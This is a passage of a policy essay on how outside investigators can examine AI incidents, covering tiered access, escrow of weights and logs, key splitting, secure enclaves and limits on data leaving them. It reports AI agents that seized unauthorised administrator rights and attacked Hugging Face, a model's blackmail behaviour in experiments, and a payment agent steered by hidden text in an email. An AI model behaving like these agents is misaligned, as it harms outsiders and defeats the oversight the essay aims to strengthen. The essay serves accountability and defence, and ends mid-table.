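There are three good reasons to give an investigator more access: the incident was severe, the evidence so far leaves an important question open, or there are signs that some of it is missing. All three arose after the attack on Hugging Face. The severity was clear by 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to a break-in at another company. In early August the investigators could match only three of fifteen sampled messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, a sign that many transcripts were missing. OpenAI responded by supplying more. Two important questions were still open at the end: whether the agents would have attacked under different instructions, and what training had taught them. Answering them would have required running the model and examining the training records, which the investigators did not do.

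Under the agreements of 2026, the developer usually decides whether to grant more access. During its pilot, Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI approves or declines. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than a private refusal, but only people at OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it can overrule the decision.

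The alternative is to fix the triggers for access in advance. An agreement might require the developer to give investigators the transcripts within two days, and let them run the model within a week, whenever an agent enters an outsider's computers without permission. The developer would accept these terms before knowing what the evidence would show, and could prepare the secure rooms and redaction tools before they were needed.

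Fixed triggers fail when they depend on someone's judgement of severity. OpenAI's staff saw the alert of 27 June and judged it tolerable. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store, but no outsider had been harmed, so a trigger based on harm would not have applied. A trigger based on an observable fact, such as an agent obtaining administrator rights that nobody gave it, would have applied six days before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also apply to many harmless accidents, so it should open only the lower tiers.

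An investigator with discretion can respond to circumstances that nobody anticipated when writing a list of triggers. But a developer will reasonably fear that an investigator with unlimited discretion will search its files for unrelated faults, and two investigators might ask for very different things after similar incidents.

Combining fixed triggers with written justification seems best. Fixed triggers would open tiers 2 and 3, where most causes can be found. To go higher, the investigator would state in writing which explanations are still plausible and why the existing evidence can't distinguish between them, the same test that defines the minimum disclosure set. The developer could offer something less sensitive that would serve the same purpose, but would have to respond within a few days, and someone outside the company would settle any dispute. Requests based on signs of missing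 evidence should need less justification, because an investigator can't describe the contents of a record that nobody has produced.

### Could tiers make investigations worse?

A developer might use tiers to stop at the lowest one that satisfies the public. OpenAI's programme partly supports this worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought that the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise. Without tiers, though, the retreat would have been harder to see. The phrase "independent evaluators" could describe both Anthropic's arrangement and Transluce's six weeks, but the published details let critics compare them within days. Casper and colleagues likewise concluded that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had. But publicity can't force a developer to go further. OpenAI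 and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details.

Delay is a more serious problem. Each move to a higher tier requires a request, a decision and often new security checks, and in the meantime logs expire and people forget details. OpenAI and METR took nine days to reach an agreement after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, and the fullest set of transcripts arrived more than two weeks after that. There can be a wait even without an emergency. Transluce announced its agreement on 13 November, but work was due to start in early December, and OpenAI had to approve each team member first.

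On the first day, a developer can at least prevent the loss of records by saving everything that investigators with top-tier access might need. Evaluators who already have clearance and a company laptop could also start at once, which is a strong practical reason to have some inside the company before an incident. Neither measure preserves staff members' memories, so investigators should interview those involved within the first week, whatever tier the case has reached.

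Early interviews also help with a more basic problem, which is that an investigator on a low tier may not know what to request. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigations should be less like verifying a company's claims and more like doing science, with investigators forming hypotheses and finding creative ways to test them. Tiers suit verification better, because it is obvious what evidence a claim calls for, while scientists need some freedom to explore.

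A catalogue of the developer's records would help investigators, as would a rule letting any employee speak to them without telling a manager. An hour-long interview with an engineer can reveal a training method, but that is a much smaller risk for the developer than opening the training records to find out what the engineer could have mentioned.

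## What can be placed in escrow, and what should release it?

Permission to see evidence is of little use if the developer has already deleted the evidence or withdraws the permission after an incident. Escrow guards against both by placing the material with a neutral holder in advance. Businesses that use escrow for software, and American states that require it for voting machines, have had problems that would also affect escrow for AI systems.

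### How software escrow works

A company that buys a payroll program usually gets only the executable version, which computers can run but programmers can't easily repair. In software escrow, the supplier deposits a copy of the source code with an independent agent, who passes it to the customer (the "beneficiary") if an agreed event occurs. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells the service, gives as examples the supplier's insolvency, the end of support and a serious breach of contract. VITA's *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency, leaves the events to negotiation and suggests one as broad as "failure to perform any obligation under the agreement".

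The deposit has to be updated as the program changes. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* gives the supplier 20 business days to make the first deposit and requires another after each new release. A contract in the archive of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, allowed 30 days for each update and required the supplier to deliver the code in a sealed parcel.

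An escrow agent who only stores a sealed deposit can't tell whether anything is missing from it. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a contract template for New York, therefore offers three levels of verification. At level 1 someone checks the files against a list, at level 2 an expert reviews whether they are complete, and at level 3 an expert builds the working program from the deposit in a clean environment. Only a full build is likely to reveal that the program needs a library that exists only on the supplier's own machines. SCL's *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment* notes that the price depends on the level of verification and how often the supplier makes deposits. A customer who saves money on verification may not discover the missing library until after the supplier's engineers have left.

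Escode, which sells escrow services, warns in *Negotiating a software escrow agreement* that escrow alone cannot guarantee that the deposit contains everything needed to maintain the program. It also advises the parties to agree in advance how long the supplier has to fix a problem, because otherwise they may argue about whether a release event has occurred. Ezel's template includes an uncorrected failure to deposit as a possible release condition, but this helps the customer only if the agent already holds a useful earlier version.

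Customers fear a supplier's insolvency most. Under American bankruptcy law, the trustee who manages a bankrupt company can "reject" its contracts, meaning that the company stops performing them. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that a customer could lose its right to use a technology this way. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. As Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) explains, the customer can now keep its rights if it goes on paying royalties. It can also keep its rights under any agreement "supplementary" to the licence, which should include escrow. The ICANN contract describes itself as supplementary for this reason. But *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008) explains that the customer generally can't force the bankrupt supplier to do anything more, such as fix bugs. The customer may therefore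 still need the source code. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (2022), a textbook chapter, also presents technology escrow as a way to avoid some of these problems.

This protection fits AI incidents poorly. The definition of intellectual property that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 1988 includes trade secrets and copyrighted works, so it probably covers weights and scaffold code. But section 365(n) protects licensees, and an outside investigator normally has no licence. An escrow agreement for investigations could grant the investigator a narrow licence to test the deposited model, though a statute written for the purpose would be safer.

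### Voting machines

Wisconsin law requires every maker of an approved electronic voting system to deposit its vote-counting code with the state's elections commission within 90 days of approval, and to update the deposit within 10 days of any change. After a valid petition for a recount, each party to the recount can send people to see the code once they have signed a confidentiality agreement. The petition is a good release condition because it is public and nobody has to judge how serious the suspected problem is. A separate state rule requires manufacturers to pay for the escrow of the code used in any election, so a newer version should not replace the one in dispute.

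Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, invoked the law on 6 December 2016. According to the Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Jill Stein Campaign Request for Access to Software Components*, a testing laboratory obtained the escrowed code for every system used in that year's election and separated out the parts that recorded and counted votes. However, the two sides disagreed about what Stein's experts could do with the code.

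Stein's campaign proposed 145 person-weeks of open-ended testing, in which experts would form theories about weaknesses in the software and test them. The manufacturers offered to run test ballots through the machines and show the audit logs, without letting anyone see the code. In March 2018 the commission rejected both plans. It allowed 36 person-weeks for reading the code on screen, scanning it with automated tools and observing the test ballots, but refused to let the experts test their theories. It reasoned that hypothetical security flaws had no bearing on whether the machines had counted correctly in November 2016.

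The manufacturers then went to court to stop the reviewers from publishing any opinion about the code. CBS 58 reported that the review remained unscheduled while the case was pending. The state's court of appeals ruled that the reviewers had to keep the code secret but could publish their conclusions, according to a summary by Hamilton Consulting. The litigation had lasted nearly four years when the state's supreme court declined to take up the case in 2020. *Stein Recount Scores Legal Wins*, an article by Schwab in a Green Party newspaper, reported that Stein and her chosen expert were still discussing how to carry out the inspection.

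North Carolina deals more directly with stale and incomplete deposits. *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems* requires manufacturers to deposit their code along with build scripts, libraries, compiling instructions and a list of the programmers. The chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the system in use, and must keep that statement true. Wilful violation is a felony, and the state can also impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation. *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems* gives state officials, party chairs and the county that bought the system the right to examine the deposit even if nothing has gone wrong.

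Those examinations are narrow too. A rule reproduced by GreenInfo, in force since February 2024, limits them to ten business days on computers with no network connection, with the manufacturer's representatives watching. Cox and Peaslee (2024), lawyers for the state's elections board and its Rules Review Commission, discussed the wording in *Request for Changes Pursuant to G.S. 150B-21.10*. The board argued that the legislature had let outsiders "review" and "examine" the material, and that neither word covers testing. Someone investigating an AI incident under the same restriction could read a scaffold's code but could not rerun the model. An escrow agreement for AI should therefore specify which tests investigators may run and what they may publish.

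### What to deposit after an AI incident

Escode already advertises escrow for AI model weights, meant to keep a customer's service going if the supplier fails. That customer needs the latest working version, whereas an investigator needs the system as it was at the time of the incident, faults included. Later deposits should therefore add to the earlier ones and never replace them. The table lists the suggested contents of an incident deposit.

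| Item | What to save | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident checkpoint | The exact weights that ran, and those of any smaller models that filtered or monitored the agent | Investigators test a successor that behaves differently |
| Scaffold | The code and its configuration on that day, and the agent's memory | A faulty permission check goes unnoticed because someone has since repaired it |
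| System instructions | The full text, including anything the software added for that user or task | Reruns omit the sentence that prompted the behaviour |
| Tool versions | Copies of the tools, a snapshot of the agent's files, and the replies it got from websites | The agent sees different results and takes another path |
| Sampling settings | The settings for how randomly the model picks each word, and any limit on its reasoning | Reruns give a misleading rate for the behaviour |
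| Logs | Raw transcripts, alerts and staff responses, all with times | Nobody knows where to restart the model |
| Training records | A catalogue of everything, with the training tasks, reward rules and earlier checkpoints that bear on the incident | Nobody can check whether training rewarded the behaviour |

Sampling settings are easy to overlook. The best known is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of the company's public interface rejects any request that sets the temperature. An outsider using that interface therefore could not reproduce an internal run that used an unusual temperature, even with the right model.

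The weights take up little space. A model with one trillion parameters needs about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive, or two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Transcripts are smaller still. The roughly 1,300 transcripts that outsiders studied after the Hugging Face attack would fill about 16 gigabytes if they averaged three million tokens each, at four bytes of text per token.

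Training material is far larger. For example, 30 trillion tokens of text would take about 120 terabytes, and a hundred thousand training environments with five gigabytes of software each would add 500 terabytes. Images and video could take much more. A company that can afford to train such a model can afford to store all this, but an escrow agent would struggle to verify it. Training material is also among the most sensitive evidence. The developer should therefore keep the bulk of it in sealed storage and deposit the catalogue and the relevant parts with the escrow agent.

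### What still runs years later?

A model's weights can't be run without software written for particular chips, which in turn depends on particular versions of drivers and libraries. Ten years after an incident, investigators may find that no current software supports the old chips. Engineers can usually adapt a model to newer ones, but different chips round numbers slightly differently. These small differences can change one word early in a long task and lead the agent to take different actions afterwards. This is a serious obstacle to reproducing one exact run, though it should matter less when investigators are measuring how often something happens across several hundred runs.

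The deposit should therefore include the software that ran the model, and a few hundred test prompts with the probabilities that the original model gave for its next words. Anyone who revives the model can then check that it still behaves as it did. Starting the model from the deposit alone, on a clean machine, and running those prompts is the equivalent of a full build. Someone should do this before sealing the deposit and repeat it every year or two, while engineers who understand the system are still available to fix any problems. Proving that the deposited model is the one that caused the incident is a separate problem.

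Developers also withdraw models quickly. Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4.1 from its own platforms on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after releasing it. To repeat the experiment in which deleting one instruction sharply reduced the model's blackmail rate, an outsider would now need Anthropic's help or another company that still offered the model. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

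Cost is the main reason. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the cost of keeping models available is roughly proportional to their number. The company kept Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, but did not promise the same for other models. Investigators need only a stored model that can be run for two weeks when an investigation requires it, which would cost far less than serving the model to the public every day.

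### Splitting the key

A developer can encrypt a deposit so that the escrow holder cannot read it. But whoever has the decryption key can open the deposit too early, refuse to open it or lose the key. The developer can reduce all three risks with a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, which splits the key among *n* people or organisations so that any *k* of them can open the deposit together and any smaller group learns nothing about the key.

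It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola while two do not. To require three holders, the developer makes the secret the constant term of a quadratic formula and picks the other two numbers at random. Suppose the secret is 5 and the random numbers are 3 and 2:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means dividing by 17 and keeping only the remainder. The first three holders receive these shares:

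- f(1) = 5 + 3 + 2 = 10
- f(2) = 5 + 6 + 8 = 19, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 5 + 9 + 18 = 32, which leaves 15

The secret is the value of the formula at x = 0. For any quadratic, the values at 1, 2 and 3 give it directly:

f(0) = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 6 + 15 = 39, which leaves 5

Two holders who pool the shares 10 and 2 learn nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one possible third share. If the third share were 14, the secret would be 4; if 16, it would be 6. A real key is far too large to guess, and the scheme uses a correspondingly large prime in place of 17.

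The developer can issue more shares from the same formula. Holders 4 and 5 would receive 15 and 2, and any three of the five could recover the secret. Two holders could lose their shares or refuse to cooperate without blocking an investigation, and two corrupt holders could not open the deposit alone. The developer could hold one of the five shares without being able to open the deposit alone or block its opening, though choosing the other four holders is harder than computing the shares.

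Splitting the key protects the deposited weights only until the holders combine their shares. Whoever then has the whole key can decrypt and copy the weights, so the holders should combine their shares only on a machine that prevents copying.

### Choosing the release conditions

Depositing evidence in escrow and opening it should have different triggers. A developer can make a sealed deposit without revealing anything, so even a minor alarm, such as an agent gaining unauthorised administrator rights, should be enough to require one. Opening the deposit should require a stronger reason because it exposes secrets.

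Automatic release after a reported incident above a set severity would be quick, but the developer often writes the report and would have a reason to understate the severity. Wisconsin's law avoids this weakness because a candidate, not the manufacturer, files the petition. An AI agreement could likewise let the victim of an attack start the release by showing that the developer's agents had entered its computers. Hugging Face could have done this after the July attack, as soon as it knew whose agents were responsible.

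A regulator could order a release in circumstances the agreement's drafters did not foresee, but only in a country that gives regulators this power. A judge can hear both sides and protect legitimate secrets, but usually too slowly for an incident involving a model still in use. Although a statute said the commission "shall grant access", Stein still spent nearly four years in litigation. Courts are therefore better suited to settling disputes about the other release conditions than to handling routine requests for access.

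A developer's refusal is harder to define, because companies seldom refuse outright. They may answer late, or supply only 300 transcripts when the investigator asked for all of them. The agreement could treat any failure to provide the requested access within seven days as a refusal, unless an arbiter accepts a less sensitive substitute. Software suppliers get a similar period to fix a problem, but this one should be short because the same model may be causing harm elsewhere.

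Insolvency is the easiest condition to prove. North Carolina's law requires the escrow agent to hand over voting-machine code once someone files for the manufacturer's bankruptcy, and that filing is a matter of record. The law also requires release if the manufacturer fails to repair the software "as agreed", which the parties could dispute for months. For an AI deposit, though, insolvency should normally change who holds the material without unsealing it. A bankrupt developer's creditors may want to sell the weights or stop paying for storage, but neither gives an investigator a reason to read the material if there has been no incident.

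### Should the weights leave the developer?

The main objection to escrow is that every extra copy of the weights adds a risk of theft. If the developer and the escrow agent each had a 1% chance of losing an unencrypted copy each year, and the risks were independent, the second copy would nearly double the overall risk, from 1% to 1.99%. A vault that held incident models from several developers would also attract more determined attackers than any one of those models would alone.

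Encrypting the deposit and splitting the key among five holders removes much of the risk of theft, because a thief would have to break into the vault and also obtain key shares from three of the holders. The risk returns when investigators run the model, because it must first be decrypted, and an escrow agent is unlikely to protect a running model as well as a developer that does so every day.

The alternative is sealed storage at the developer, where the company keeps the encrypted copy on its own premises and outsiders hold the shares of the key. This doesn't create another place the file could be stolen from, and if an outsider keeps a fingerprint of the file, the company can't alter it without detection. But the company can still destroy the file or refuse to give anyone access to it. OpenAI has stored the research model from the Hugging Face attack without outside key holders, as far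 as it has disclosed, and it alone decides whether anyone will run that model again.

Some developers preserve models voluntarily. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of every later model it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI developers.

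The promise is valuable to future investigators, though it was not written for them. It covers weights and a report that includes an interview with the retiring model, but not scaffolds, logs or training records. It lapses if the company closes, which is when outsiders would most need a copy held elsewhere. A similar promise from OpenAI might not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because coverage would have depended on whether OpenAI judged the model's internal use to be significant.

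For most incidents, the deposit is best divided. The scaffold, system instructions, settings and logs are small and cannot be used to run the model, so they can go to an outside holder at once, encrypted to protect users' data. The weights can stay in sealed storage at the developer if outsiders hold enough shares of the key to open it. The contract should also give those outsiders the right to test on the developer's machines and impose heavy penalties if the file disappears. If the developer breaks these terms or its finances become doubtful, an encrypted copy of the weights should go to an outside holder. The transfer has to happen before any bankruptcy filing, since a trustee might block it afterwards.

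Open-weight models such as Kimi K2 Thinking don't need these precautions because anyone can already download them, so an archive could store every version without exposing a secret. Investigators would still need the scaffold and logs from whoever ran the model, which may be a small company unfamiliar with escrow.

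## Can investigators test a model without being able to copy it?

Courts have long let a company's opponents read its source code in secure rooms without taking a copy away. This works well for code and training records. To run a model that its developer won't hand over, investigators need either a secure enclave, which protects the model with hardware instead of guards, or a remote interface, through which they send experiments to the developer's own machines.

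### Reading Toyota's code

In March 2010, after many drivers had reported that their Toyotas sped up on their own, the US road safety regulator began a study of the cars' electronics and brought in engineers from NASA. According to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, 30 NASA engineers spent ten months on the study and examined more than 280,000 lines of software, partly with three automated tools. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in 2011 that they had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations.

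People suing Toyota then had their own experts examine the code. PVS-Studio's *Toyota*, a blog post from a company that sells code-checking software, says the experts worked for 20 months in a hotel room under round-the-clock guard, with no phones, no internet and no papers in or out. One of them, Michael Barr, concluded that the software had bugs that could cause unintended acceleration and that the safeguards against such faults were inadequate. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury that heard his evidence found Toyota liable for a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry.

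The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because NASA looked for evidence that electronics had caused the accelerations drivers reported, while much of Barr's case was that the code could do so. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of the official conclusion, pointed out that NASA itself had found ways for the throttle to open against the driver's command without the car recording an error code. If a fault can leave no error code, the absence of one in a crashed car proves little either way. Whether the software caused particular crashes is still disputed.

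The public can check only one side of this dispute. NASA's 134-page software analysis is available as an appendix to *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, but the experts' report of about 800 pages stayed secret.

### The sandbox in San Francisco

The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data, and proposed that the publishers search it themselves in a room in San Francisco. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) gave them a laptop that could connect to the computer holding the data but not to any unauthorised device. Under a similar agreement with a group of authors, quoted in Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), visitors had to show identification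 and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

In a motion for sanctions, the publishers complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of work (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) calls this an accident and reports, citing court documents, that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times should not have been using for storage. OpenAI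 says the Times only needed to run its searches again.

The publishers spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. They now allege that OpenAI could search the data all along and had already looked for their articles, and say they learned this from an OpenAI witness in April 2026. The public version of their sanctions motion hides most of that testimony. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

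Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its staff could destroy the visitors' work by making an ordinary change to a computer. Investigators in a secure room need storage that the developer can't read or alter, and a backup. They and the developer should agree on the software before the first visit. The developer should also have to disclose any search tools it has and any relevant searches it has run, just as a party to an NTSB investigation must share its internal reviews. A *Joint Stipulation* (2025) in a copyright case against Anthropic includes another useful requirement, that the secured computer contain a directory of the training data with brief descriptions of its layout and format.

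### How a secure enclave works

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory, including the weights of a running model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave can prevent this when a model's owner and an outside tester each want to keep secrets from the other.

The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

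The next step is attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software is running inside. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the hashes together with a random number the outsider has just supplied, which stops anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one. The hashes are useful only to someone who knows which software produced them. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from public source code and get the same hashes.

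The developer checks the hashes in this statement against the software it approved. If they all match, it releases the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can recover it. If anyone had changed the test program, the hashes would differ and the weights would stay encrypted.

The last step is to control what leaves the enclave. The enclave has no screen or remote login, and the approved program can send results only to destinations both sides have agreed on. Encryption does not protect the weights if the developer carelessly approves a program that outputs them.

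### One experiment from submission to result

Suppose the investigator of the £40,000 payment wants to run the 200 trials in an enclave, 50 for each combination of email (with or without the hidden text) and request (vague or clear).

The developer first supplies a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real one but has worthless weights. The investigator uses it to write and debug a program that restarts the agent from the saved record, simulates the bank, and counts payments. The investigator then submits the program to the enclave with a rule that only four counts may leave.

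Each side reviews the other's code. The developer can see that the investigator's program counts payments, but it can't see the altered emails and requests, because those are data. The investigator must check that the developer's code won't copy that data out of the enclave. If the developer wants to hide part of its code, software in the enclave can confirm that the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send anything over a network.

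Both sides then check the attestation, upload their secrets over encrypted connections and approve the run. Suppose the agent pays 47 times out of 50 when it has both the hidden text and the vague request, and no more than 4 times with any other combination. The investigator has then learned, without ever holding the weights, that the text and the request worked together. The developer has seen neither the altered texts nor the counts. The only extra power that the side hosting the enclave has is to switch it off.

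### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for arranging such runs, tried the process in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. In place of their secrets, the two sides used GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, and five rows from a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving files and running the computation took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation.

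The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect came two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that two outside testers had evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. One was AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which used dangerous prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The other was Singapore's AI safety institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

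The testers still had to trust Google. AVERI could not have all the code inspected, because rewriting the model's software to use only open-source parts would have been too much work for the project. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code when it accepted the arrangement. Accepting it was reasonable when the worst likely outcome was a spoiled set of test questions. An investigator who suspects a developer of hiding the cause of an incident should insist on another company's cloud and a separate verifier.

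Public bodies continue to take an interest. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data and models.

### Speed and model size

Early enclaves were very slow. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs an agreed test on a model and publishes a single overall score, with a signed statement tying the score to that model and test. The prototype had no GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs large models. It ran Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, at 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an unprotected GPU. If each of the 200 payment trials took 10,000 tokens, they would need more than twelve days instead of under three hours. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, since similar processors without an enclave ran at only 2.04 tokens a second.

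Limited memory is a worse problem for investigators. Schnabl and colleagues had to round the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit them into the enclave's memory. On a general knowledge test, the rounded model scored 51.4%, while a more precise version on the GPU scored 58.9%. An investigator who tests a rounded copy may be studying a model that behaves differently from the one in the incident.

Newer chips largely solve both problems. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which encrypt the links between them. Well-configured models ran 1% to 3% slower with protection, and badly configured ones 30% to 40% slower. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the main processor sends to a GPU, so software that bundles commands avoids most of the delay. The largest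 model, with 397 billion parameters, lost 2% to 11% of its speed, depending on input length. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%, which is tolerable for an investigator who wants to fine-tune a copy. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

Each of those chips has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Eight of them could hold a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each and leave about 460 gigabytes for running it, though the study didn't test this. Larger models need several machines. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe enclaves that span several machines as the next milestone, so for now investigators may not be able to test the very largest models this way.

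Comparing checkpoints takes more time, because each one has to be encrypted on its way into the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that when an H100, an older Nvidia chip, had to keep swapping models, throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid saw loading speeds fall from 51.6 gigabytes a second to 3.5 with protection on. At that speed, a terabyte would take about five minutes to load instead of 20 seconds. Loading 50 checkpoints of that size would take about four hours, which is short enough for an investigation.

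### Remote experiments on activations

A remote interface doesn't need an enclave, because the model stays on the developer's machines. For reruns, the interface can be much like the one customers use.

Experiments on activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, call for a different setup. An investigator may want to know whether the payment agent's activations just before it paid resembled those in cases where somebody really had approved the change. A tool such as NNsight lets researchers write the steps of such an experiment on their own computer, and the machine that holds the model carries them out later. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest adding NNsight to enclaves so that outsiders could propose experiments without learning the details of a model's design. In their own pilot, however, the outside researcher could see the whole design.

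The comparison has to happen where the model runs because activations take up so much space. A model with 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers, generates about 3.3 megabytes of activations per token. A transcript of 100,000 tokens would yield roughly 330 gigabytes, while the similarity scores for all those tokens would take up less than half a megabyte.

Enclaves also restrict measurements of the GPU. Asad and Grunseid note that Nvidia disables detailed profiling in protected mode, because precise timings could reveal what is in memory. Few incident investigators would need those timings, but an engineer might need them to find out why a revived model runs incorrectly.

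### How much could leak through the results?

Suppose a dishonest investigator gets approval for a program that reads the weights and hides them in its output. If the weights occupy one terabyte and the developer limits output to one gigabyte a day, copying them takes about 1,000 days. If the same model were stored at two bytes per parameter instead of one, copying it would take 2,000 days. But ten investigators with separate allowances could copy the one-terabyte version in 100 days, so the cap must apply to all investigators combined.

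A daily cap protects other secrets much less well.

| What leaves | Approximate size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days |
| Raw activations for one transcript of 100,000 tokens | 330 gigabytes | 330 days |
| 750,000 worked answers of 10,000 tokens each | 30 gigabytes | 30 days |
| A one-page description of a training method | 3 kilobytes | Less than a second |
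| 200 yes-or-no results | 25 bytes | Less than a second |

A rival could imitate the model without its weights by training on its answers. Developers often train one model on another's answers, and the second model can pick up much of the first's skill, especially if the answers include the raw reasoning. Schnabl and colleagues concede that their enclave does not stop users from extracting a model's abilities this way. To prevent imitation, a developer has to limit the number and variety of questions. These limits need not hinder an investigation, since a few hundred reruns of one suspicious payment would teach a rival's model very little.

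No cap on the data leaving an enclave can protect a training method that fits on one page, because an investigator who understands it can remember it. The enclave helps only when the investigator doesn't need to understand the secret, for example when a classifier searches the training records inside the enclave and returns a count.

The cap can also be far below a gigabyte. The payment experiment's 200 outcomes fit into 25 bytes. Under a cap of one megabyte a day, copying a terabyte would take more than 2,700 years.

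### Where the protection fails

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, attacks that interfere with an enclave while it runs, and a 2025 attack that makes two memory addresses point to the same location. Such attacks are easiest for whoever controls the machine, so it matters who hosts it. A developer that breaks into an enclave on its own premises already has the weights, but it could read the investigator's tests, and it could forge an attestation if it also extracted the chip's signing key. If an outside body hosts the enclave, the same attack could expose the developer's weights. It is usually better for the developer to host, because nobody can recall a stolen model, while an investigator can check suspicious results against the original transcripts.

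Both sides also have to trust the chip maker, which keeps the lowest layer of its software closed and vouches for every signature. Even careful reviewers may not examine this layer. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a separate service that also relies on protected hardware, but the review excluded the part built on AMD's enclave technology.

Approving every experiment in advance is hard when investigators don't yet know what they are looking for. At 28 minutes per approval, 200 different programs would take everyone involved 93 hours. Trask, Messing and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now delay this work more than computing does. A sensible agreement would approve a kind of experiment instead of each run. The investigator could change any wording and run up to 10,000 trials, provided the program stayed the same and returned only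 counts. That would suit tests like AISI's replays of Mythos 5, in which the researchers mainly changed what the model had read. It would not suit an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents used live websites and one another's messages. Someone would have to rebuild those conditions inside the enclave and get the developer to approve them.

Strict filters can also remove evidence that investigators need. An investigator who saw only four counts would have missed the words "bank change approved, see note of 3 March", which pointed to a fifth explanation for the payment. Privacy filters carry the same risk. In the New York Times case, OpenAI redacted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations so heavily that the judge called it "unusable", according to the news plaintiffs. OpenAI says the redaction was meant to mask users' private information. Investigators should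 be able to read full transcripts in a secure room, even when only numbers can leave it.

### Which method suits which investigation?

| Method | What it protects well | What it protects badly | Investigations it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
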